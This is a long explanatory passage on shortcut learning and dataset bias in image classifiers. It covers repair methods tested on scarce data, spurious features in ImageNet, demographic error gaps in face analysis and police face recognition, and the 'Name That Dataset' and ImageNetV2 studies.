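The reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender tested these methods with scarce data, using nine datasets other than Waterbirds. Eight of them had 800 training and 200 validation images, and their smallest groups had eight images for training and two for validation. The shortcuts included the brightness of the background, the opacity of a watermark and the colour of tissue samples from different hospitals. The ninth dataset consisted of microscope images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs develop. Follicle size was a natural shortcut for growth stage, and the smallest group had 93 training images.

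They trained one network on each dataset and tried several ways to repair it. The table shows simple averages of their results over the nine datasets, from the runs in which the methods that need group labels had the true labels.

| Method | Mean accuracy over the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
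| Penalty on the shortcut (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO worked better than last-layer retraining. It raised mean group accuracy on all nine datasets, though sometimes by less than a percentage point, and it often needed hundreds of passes through the data. Neither method did nearly as well on these datasets as it had on Waterbirds.

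Delzer and Bender tested both last-layer retraining and group DRO under unfavorable conditions. They had no spare images, so they retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, which Kirichenko and colleagues advise against. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. Group DRO had a similar problem because they applied it to already trained networks instead of using it from the start. Their networks also began with random weights, while those in the Waterbirds experiments were pretrained on ImageNet. This may have left Delzer and Bender's encoders with poorer features to reweight.

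The follicle pictures support this explanation. There were 93 pictures per group, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before retraining. Retraining its last layer raised mean group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, the second-best result on this dataset. When a method performs badly with eight conflicting images, collecting more of them may help more than switching methods.

RR-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that separates images with the shortcut from those without it, then trains the network further with a penalty on how much its output changes along that direction. The method did well with the true group labels but was sensitive to its settings. With labels from SpRAy, the program that sorts heatmaps into groups, its mean group accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, worse than with no repair.

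Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop, came first on six of the nine datasets. It needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher to judge whether an altered picture still belongs to its original class. The teacher here was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, so the method benefited from information the other methods lacked. In practice a human expert could do this job, but would have to judge several altered copies of every image. The method failed on one version of the tissue samples, where mean accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Last-layer retraining gave the best mean accuracy there.

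### Bird feeders and hummingbirds

ImageNet was not designed to contain shortcuts, and its 1,000 classes make it impractical to label every background by hand. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) developed a faster way to search the dataset for what they call harmful spurious features, which are strong enough to trigger a label when the object is missing.

They started with the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. For each class, they multiplied every feature by its weight, which gives that feature's contribution to the class score. They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns of variation in a set of numbers, to these contributions across all the training images of the class. This splits the score into parts:

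score for class k = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α_d,

where each α measures how much one pattern contributes for a given picture. In the hummingbird class, one pattern corresponded to the red feeders that people hang up for the birds. A feeder was visible in 15% of the training images, and part of one in another 15%.

To see what each pattern stood for, they started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to make one α as large as possible. For the feeder pattern, this produced something like a feeder with no bird. A person then looked at the ten most suspicious patterns in each class, along with the five training images where each pattern was strongest and their heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

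Neuhaus and colleagues then tested the features on real photographs. They searched a separate collection of nine million pictures, and the photo site Flickr where necessary, for images that showed the feature without the object. Four classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without birds as "hummingbird". Some of these pictures showed bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Graffiti triggered "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves triggered "koala". The ordinary test set would not reveal such errors, because it has few pictures of feeders without hummingbirds.

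A second kind of error occurs when two classes share a feature. Both fireboats and fountains produce jets of water, but jets were more common in the training pictures of fireboats, so the classifiers labelled many fountains "fireboat".

From these searches they built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 pictures for each of 100 features. They test, for example, whether a model predicts "hummingbird" more strongly for real hummingbirds in the ImageNet test set than for feeders without birds. The model's score is the AUC for this comparison, averaged over the 100 classes. A perfect model would get 1.

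These pictures are real, so one objection to Waterbirds does not apply to them, but they are not a random sample. Neuhaus and colleagues included a picture only if at least two of four chosen classifiers got it wrong. Spurious ImageNet therefore shows that the shortcuts affect the classification of real photographs, but like Waterbirds it does not measure how often a user would encounter a shortcut.

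### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Once Neuhaus and colleagues had identified a pattern as spurious, they could remove its effect without retraining the classifier. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts the pattern's α from the class score whenever α is positive. If a picture of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird", 6 of which come from the feeder, the corrected score is 3, and the classifier chooses "bee", which scores 5. For the attack-resistant ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. They do not consider this drop a real loss, because the classifier had got some of those pictures right only by using the shortcut. In classes such as "puck", the object is often not visible in the cropped test picture.

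SpuFix removes only the patterns that someone has found. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) showed why this limitation matters for repair methods in general. It tested them on images with several shortcuts at once, including pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object were cues to the type of car. Many methods that reduced a network's reliance on one of these cues increased its reliance on the other.

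The way networks learn helps explain this. With the usual two-class loss, training updates the weight of each cue present in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Suppose the background alone brings p to 0.95, so that 1 − p is only 0.05. If a repair method makes the background useless and p falls to 0.70, 1 − p rises to 0.30, and the updates to the other cues become six times as large. This affects the weight of the car's shape, as the developer intended, but also that of the second object. If that object is easier to learn than the shape, the network may exchange one shortcut for another.

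Waterbirds cannot reveal this problem because its four groups are labelled for only one shortcut, the background. A developer who balances the backgrounds may see worst-group accuracy rise while the network comes to depend on an unlabelled cue. Labelling more cues rapidly increases the number of groups. Two classes and three binary cues give 16 groups, and ten binary cues give 2,048. Many of those groups would contain no training images, so group DRO and last-layer retraining could not cover every combination.

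### Does scale cure the problem?

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested much larger models on Spurious ImageNet, some trained on far more data than the standard 1,000-class set. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. LAION-2B contains roughly two billion captioned images from the web, and researchers use it to train CLIP-type models.

| Model | Main training data | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
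|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | LAION-2B, then 1,000 classes | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | 86.0% | 0.917 |

More data helped, but the amount was not the only factor. The CLIP version of ConvNeXt-L was the most accurate of the three on ordinary ImageNet pictures, yet it relied more on shortcuts than the version trained on ImageNet-21k. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. These extra labels break the link between the cue and the class, just as adding cows on sand to the cow classifier's training set would.

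Models trained on the larger collection still relied on some shortcuts. Flags triggered the label "flagpole", and shop fronts triggered "bookshop". These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are outdated, but the comparison between kinds of training data is still useful.

CounterAnimal, a test set from 2024, contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models were clearly less accurate when the surroundings were uncommon, while models trained on ImageNet lost much less accuracy. However, the researchers chose the surroundings by finding where a CLIP model did badly, so the result does not prove that ImageNet models are more robust in general. A test set built around the weaknesses of an ImageNet model might have given the opposite result.

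Vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, so researchers can test more than whether they label it correctly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to a well-known logo, and asked the models to count the legs or stripes. The leading models of the time usually gave the normal number, using the animal's identity as a shortcut for how many legs it had.

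In ordinary photographs, answering "four" is a good shortcut. Nearly every dog has four legs and some are often hidden, so this answer will be right more often than a count of the visible legs. The shortcut fails when the purpose is to find exceptions, as when a vet examines an injured animal or a factory checks its products for missing parts. The altered pictures show that a model's learned associations about dogs can override what is in the image. Like the birds pasted onto forests, they cannot show how often this leads to wrong answers in use.

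SpuriVerse, also from 2025, collected a model's wrong answers to questions about real images, picked out those that seemed to come from a spurious correlation, and checked them by generating new pictures with the same misleading cue. The leading models did poorly on the resulting questions. Training a model on the generated pictures improved its accuracy, even for kinds of correlation that it had not been trained on. The benchmark is closer to real use than Waterbirds, but it cannot show how often these mistakes occur because it was built only from cases where a model had failed.

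Both tests scored models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced, so the scores do not show how well the strongest models of 2026 would perform. A higher score on the same pictures would not prove that a newer model is better at the task, because the pictures and their answers have been public for over a year and may have been in its training data. A fair test of a current model needs newly altered pictures, each paired with its original. The pattern of wrong answers can also help explain why a model fails. If it answers "four" for dogs with three legs and for dogs with five, it is relying on what it learned about dogs in training. If its errors are scattered and become rarer when the picture is enlarged, the legs were probably too small for it to detect, which is a sensing limit.

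## Face analysis systems and skewed training sets

Researchers who build a benchmark like Waterbirds know the size of every group in it. Companies that sell face analysis software rarely disclose their training photographs, so outsiders usually don't know the group sizes. They can still assemble a balanced set of test pictures and measure the errors for each group separately. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades* for programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female.

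### A test set of parliamentarians

The researchers needed portraits of identifiable people with a wide range of skin tones and roughly as many women as men. Parliaments publish photographs of their members, so the researchers used a ranking of parliaments by share of women to choose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark contains 1,270 people. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Annotators labelled everyone female or male from names, titles and appearance, because the programs offered only those two answers.

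Buolamwini and Gebru also labelled one photograph of each person in two older benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| IJB-A (2015) | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience (2014) | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

IJB-A is a US government benchmark that was meant to be geographically diverse, yet only 22 of its 500 people were darker-skinned women. A 2014 estimate put the LFW dataset, long the standard test for face recognition, at 77.5% male and 83.5% white.

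These are all test sets. The companies did not describe their training pictures, so any skew in those can only be inferred. A skewed test set makes errors easy to miss, but it does not cause them.

### One average, four error rates

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| Program | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
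|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Weighting the four error rates by group size gives Microsoft's average:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3.

Darker women made up about a fifth of the test set and accounted for 70% of Microsoft's errors. With IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's same four error rates would average 2.2%, and IBM's average would fall from 12.1% to 5.1%, even though neither program would be any better at classifying darker women. Real error rates on IJB-A could well be higher, because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits do.

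The paper seems to have swapped the names of two of its measures. It defines the error rate as the share of wrong answers among the faces that a program labelled female (or male), but its numbers are consistent only if the error rate is the share of women (or men) whom the program misclassified. For example, if Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7% of the women and 2.6% of the men, then 96.5% of the faces it labelled female were women, and the paper lists 96.5% as the true positive rate. This doesn't change the conclusion about darker women.

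Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs might explain the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp and evenly lit and showed both lighter and darker people. Among these, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Only 27 of the portraits showed lighter women, so a program with a true error rate of 10% for them would classify all 27 correctly about 6% of the time.

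The South African results make it unlikely that bad photographs from particular countries caused the gap. The camera could still have contributed, because a single exposure setting can record less detail in darker skin even when the lighting is the same for everyone. The low error rates for darker men don't rule this out, since a program that tends to answer "male" when it can't make out a face would be right about darker men and wrong about darker women.

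### The same portraits in a second audit

In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published a second audit, *Actionable Auditing*. They ran the same portraits through newer versions of the three programs and added ones from Amazon and Kairos.

| Program | Darker women, first audit | Darker women, second audit | All, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
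| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

Amazon's program did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the worst programs in the first audit, although Amazon had had time to read that audit's results.

The second audit is also good evidence that the camera caused few of the errors. Microsoft's new program correctly classified nearly all the darker women in the same photographs, so the pixels must have contained enough information. A sensing limit could account for at most 1.5 percentage points of the original 20.8% error rate. Microsoft attributed the improvement partly to new training pictures chosen for skin tone, sex and age, but it had also changed the classifier, so the audit does not show how much each change contributed.

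The companies might have tuned their programs to the parliamentarians, who were well known by then. *Saving Face* (2020) used a different collection of photographs, CelebSET. The gap in error rates between lighter men and darker women was only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which had also updated its program after the audit. It was 19.10 points for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had included. Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps on this task, and *Saving Face* suggests that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

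### Matching faces is a different task

Amazon objected to the 2019 audit, arguing that how well a program guesses someone's sex shows little about its ability to recognise who they are. The tasks do differ. A matching program runs two faces through an encoder, scores how similar the results are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. It can miss a match between two pictures of the same person or report a false match between different people. The audit's results on the parliamentarians don't show how often a program makes either error.

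Falsely matching a face can do more harm than misclassifying someone's sex. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition as of March 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that most of the 189 face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently for different demographic groups. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while the rate of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three.

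The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* quotes an example with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was ten times that for white men, which puts the latter at 0.01%. The association points out that all these rates are at or below a tenth of one percent. That is reassuring when a phone compares one face with its owner's, but less so when police search a large collection. If a program compares a face with N photographs one by one, and the comparisons are independent,

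chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N.

With 1,000 photographs of other people from the same group, the chance is about 10% for a white man and 63% for a Black woman. NIST warns that this formula does not apply to some search programs, which work differently.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, compares algorithms submitted to its continuing tests. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match overall. The report gives the best and worst rates among groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio between them. Both people in a comparison belong to the same group, and the photographs are high-quality portraits.

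A small difference in average scores between two groups can produce a large ratio between their false match rates. Suppose comparisons between different people produce scores with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 0.08 in both groups. If the average is 0.30 in one group and 0.35 in the other, a threshold of 0.60 gives false match rates of about 0.009% and 0.09%, a tenfold difference.

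### Members of Congress and arrest photographs

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The program falsely matched 28 members. The group had left the confidence threshold at the default of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use 99%, and that it had found no false matches at that setting in its own test with more than 850,000 faces.

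Amazon was right that the threshold mattered, but 80% was the default in its software, and a customer could easily have kept it without knowing to change it. A count of false matches also doesn't show how many correct matches the stricter setting would miss.

About 39% of the falsely matched members were people of colour, compared with 20% of Congress. If every member had been equally likely to be falsely matched, such an excess would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The program may not have been the only cause. Most false matches pair people who look alike, so a Black member of Congress is more likely to be falsely matched when the collection contains many photographs of Black people.

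### What the threshold does in UK police systems

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, avoided this problem by using a balanced database. It tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police use this system for around 25,000 searches a month, across about 19 million photographs.

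The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men. The database included another picture of the volunteer in only some of the searches. In the rest, anyone the software returned was a false candidate.

| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, all searches | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
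| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

When the threshold is lowered from 0.90 to 0.80, the system finds about 7% more of the people who are in the database. But in searches for Black women who are not in the database, the share that return someone else rises from zero to one in ten. For Black men, that share is only 0.4% at 0.80, so an average for all Black people would hide most of the disparity, as the averages in the first audit did.

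The Home Office reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office also says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every candidate, so a false candidate does not lead directly to an arrest. A false candidate puts the person in the custody photograph at risk, because police may wrongly consider them a suspect.

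A stricter setting has a drawback for the police too. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The National Physical Laboratory also estimated who the false candidates would be if searches followed national arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, White men would make up 29% of the top false candidates and Black women 9%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of people to search for can affect the demographic balance of false candidates more than bias in the algorithm does. This is true of the totals, but White men account for 69% of the arrests in its figures and Black women for 1%. Black women's share of the false candidates would be about nine times their share of arrests.

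Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) found no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. At 7,727, a gap in missed matches reappeared, with the software finding 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and mostly showed the face from the front. For blurred security footage, there may be no threshold that avoids all errors.

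### Live cameras and small numbers

Police also use software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police at five street deployments. At the default threshold of 0.60, seven volunteers triggered false matches, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When the threshold was lowered to 0.58 and 0.56, false matches were more common and affected significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or White ones.

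The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found the same pattern in another system. With a watchlist of 180,000, much larger than police have used, and a threshold of 40, the false alert rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for White women. At a threshold of 55, only three volunteers triggered false alerts, so the laboratory found no significant difference and classed the system as equitable at that threshold for smaller watchlists.

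This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With three people, a test can miss even a large difference between groups. The higher threshold makes false alerts rarer for everyone, but it may leave the ratio between groups unchanged or even increase it. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were false, which is too few to compare groups reliably.

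### How much comes from the camera

NIST gives different explanations for the two kinds of matching error. False match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that a group was rare in the training pictures. Missed matches depend strongly on image quality, so a camera can cause a gap between groups by underexposing dark skin, overexposing fair skin or being mounted at the wrong height for very tall or short people.

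Some of the best evidence for the role of training data comes from NIST's 2019 report. Many algorithms produced more false matches for East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but several developed in China did not. NIST tested all of them on the same photographs, so the camera did not cause this difference between algorithms. The Chinese developers probably trained on more East Asian faces, but NIST could not check this because it had no access to the training sets.

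In 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security tested how the camera affects missed matches. In the experiment, 363 volunteers walked through eleven commercial face-capture systems, and Cynthia Cook and her colleagues scored all the pictures with the same matching algorithm. People whose skin reflected less light took longer to process and had lower similarity scores with their own earlier photographs. Skin reflectance predicted these effects better than race did. The effect on the scores varied between systems and almost disappeared with the best one.

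Because the matching algorithm was always the same, the differences between systems must have come from how they captured the images. Better equipment can therefore remove most of this gap without retraining. But the experiment compared pictures of the same person, so its results are little help in explaining why one group has more false matches than another.

Members of the same research programme later compared skin tone in photographs with readings from an instrument held against the skin. Estimates from photographs of the same person varied widely unless the camera, background and lighting were tightly controlled, and Fitzpatrick types predicted measured skin tone poorly. This weakens any audit that reads skin type from photographs, including Buolamwini and Gebru's audit using parliamentarians. The effect on their results is probably limited, because they used only two broad categories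 and chose countries at opposite ends of the skin-tone range.

A system can also appear biased because the camera's view of one group is blocked more often. In Mansfield's street test, the NEC system recognised 83% of volunteers under 20 and 90% of older ones. All the volunteers under 18 came on the busiest day, when taller people often hid shorter ones from the camera, a problem that more training pictures of teenagers would not have fixed.

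In 2018, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues tested how skin tone affects classifiers that guess a person's sex by changing only the skin tone in photographs of faces. They found that it was not the main cause of the errors on darker women. Their analysis suggested that the errors were related to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to make-up, which the classifiers treated as a sign of a female face. This fits Buolamwini and Gebru's suggestion that darker skin may go together with facial features or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

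In June 2015, in one of the best-known failures, Google Photos labelled pictures of the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the program from using the label, which did not fix the cause of the error. People often cite the case as an example of skewed training data. That is plausible, but Google never published an analysis of the cause. The error could have come from too few Black faces in the training data, poor exposure in the pictures themselves, or both.

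## How networks recognise the dataset or camera an image came from

Auditors can count only what they already suspect matters, such as the number of women in a collection of faces, but image collections also differ in ways that nobody has thought to count. Researchers can detect such differences by training a classifier to tell which collection a picture came from. If it beats chance on new pictures, the collections differ in some consistent way.

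In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve well-known collections a picture came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". They trained it on 1,000 pictures from each collection. It identified the right collection for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

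Part of this is unsurprising, because some collections showed whole street scenes and others showed single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had cars seen from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

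### Training on one collection and testing on another

To find out whether such differences matter, Torralba and Efros trained car and person detectors on each of six datasets and tested each detector on all six. The table gives average precision for finding pictures that contain a car.

| Test collection | Trained on the same collection | Trained on another (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 10.6% |
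| LabelMe | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 39.4% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 34.1% |
| Average | 53.4% | 27.5% |

Each row compares classifiers on the same pictures, so the difficulty of the test cannot explain the gap. Torralba and Efros also compared each classifier's score on its own dataset with its scores on the others, which is less reliable because the datasets differ in difficulty. By that measure, the ImageNet classifier for people did 63% better on the other datasets, because Caltech-101 and MSRC were so easy. Training and testing on the same dataset did not always give the best score. On PASCAL VOC's cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 36.0%, slightly above the one trained on PASCAL VOC.

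Torralba and Efros suggest four sources of bias. People select certain kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in habitual ways (in a web search for "mug", nearly all the handles pointed right), and annotators disagree about what a label covers. The fourth source is the choice of pictures without the object. A classifier can learn to recognise boats by detecting water, unless the collection also has plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. When Torralba and Efros tested car detectors against background pictures from all six collections, average precision fell by 16% to 20% for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC, but not for ImageNet, whose background pictures were more varied.

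They also estimated how useful pictures from one collection are for training a model to work on another. For detecting cars in PASCAL VOC, one LabelMe picture was as useful as 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC picture. Accuracy grows slowly with the size of the training set, so a modest improvement takes about ten times as many pictures. A developer who starts with 1,250 PASCAL VOC pictures would need 12,500 from PASCAL VOC, or about 12,500 / 0.26 = 48,000 from LabelMe.

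### The same game with pictures from the web

Researchers have since built datasets far larger than those of 2011, hoping to cover the visual world more evenly. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the 2011 test with three of them: YFCC, which has 100 million pictures from Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned pictures from the internet; and DataComp, with a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained a modern network on a million pictures from each. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked.

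Liu and He tried all 20 combinations of three collections from a set of six, and accuracy was above 80% for 16 of them. It was lowest, at 62.8%, for CC, DataComp and LAION, probably because DataComp and LAION both draw on Common Crawl. Even a network with only 7,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the usual number, reached 72.4% on the original three collections.

To see what pure memorising would look like, Liu and He drew three fake collections at random from YFCC, with no real difference between them to learn. Without data augmentation, the network memorised 10,000 pictures from each but scored about 33% on new ones, which is chance level. With 100,000 from each, it could no longer fit even the training pictures. On the real collections, also without augmentation, accuracy on new pictures rose from 43.2% with 10,000 training pictures per collection to 76.8% with a million.

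"A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias" also tested whether the network was only reading traces of file compression, by retraining and testing it on degraded pictures. The network reached 78.1% accuracy on heavily blurred pictures and 68.4% on pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Compression traces should not survive such treatment, so most of the accuracy must come from something else. Researchers who tried to sort the pictures by dataset themselves mentioned white backgrounds and product pictures in DataComp and people and scenery in YFCC, but nobody knows exactly what the network used.

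The 84.7% accuracy in naming the dataset does not show that these collections produce bad classifiers. A network trained to find cows gains nothing by naming the dataset, just as a network that can identify a hospital from an X-ray need not use the hospital in its diagnosis. In a more direct test, Liu and He trained a network on each of six collections without labels and measured the training loss on new pictures from all six. Pictures from each collection had the lowest loss with the network trained on that collection. Training on an equal mix of all six, with no more pictures in total, gave the lowest average loss (1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best single collection). This loss does not measure how many pictures a finished classifier would get wrong, but the result suggests that mixing sources can reduce dataset bias without more training pictures.

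### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019, developers had been comparing their networks on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade, and might have adapted their designs to those particular pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the original method as closely as possible. They took Flickr pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals, showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48, and asked the workers to pick those that showed a given class. The final set has 10,000 pictures.

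Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, random sampling accounts for only about a point either way. But the networks stayed in almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A network with 70% accuracy on the original set should get 57.5% on the new one, and a network with 80% should get 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the original set therefore corresponds to an 11.1-point gain on the new one. If developers had merely been fitting their designs to the original images, later networks should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that such overfitting was an unlikely explanation for the drop, though they could not exclude a form of it that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount.

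They favoured the explanation that the new pictures were slightly harder. They measured how easy a picture was by its selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They then built three versions of the test set from the same pool.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
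| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The first row is puzzling because the original pictures had an average frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been about equally easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an error in the matching. They compare it to matching a pile of trick coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will also land heads each time. Matching the piles by these results will pair those fair coins with trick ones, although the fair coins will land heads only half the time on later flips.

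Recht and colleagues had as few as ten workers judge each picture, so some mediocre Flickr pictures got high selection frequencies by luck. In Engstrom's simplified model, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set has the same mix of easy and hard pictures as ImageNet, and the rest has the mix of the unfiltered Flickr pool. Here n is the number of workers per picture, and α and β describe how the true frequencies are spread. With ten workers and α = β = 2, about 29% of the set has the unfiltered mix.

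When Engstrom and colleagues showed the pictures to 40 new workers each, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from harder pictures unintentionally included in the new set, and a smaller part may be a real failure to generalise. Liu and He trained a network to tell the two sets apart using 8,000 pictures from each, and it was right about new pictures 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That result doesn't show whether the network relied on the difficulty of the pictures or some other difference between the sets.

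### Household objects in odd positions

ImageNetV2 repeated ImageNet's original collection method, while ObjectNet, one of the stress tests that D'Amour's group used, deliberately varies the background, rotation and viewpoint. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), online workers used a phone app to take ObjectNet's 50,000 pictures of everyday objects in 313 classes. Barbu and colleagues, who created ObjectNet, reported that accuracy was about 40% to 45% lower on it than on ImageNet.

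The test setup also accounts for part of this drop. Many of the pictures show several objects, and a classifier gets no credit for naming a lamp when the label is the chair beside it. When *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* gave the models only the labelled object, performance improved by 20% to 30%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping. Cropping identifies the intended object, removes the background and makes the object larger, and these results don't show how much each contributes. ObjectNet also has biases of its own. According to *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), it contains only common, movable indoor objects, and none that are very large, tiny, fragile or dangerous.

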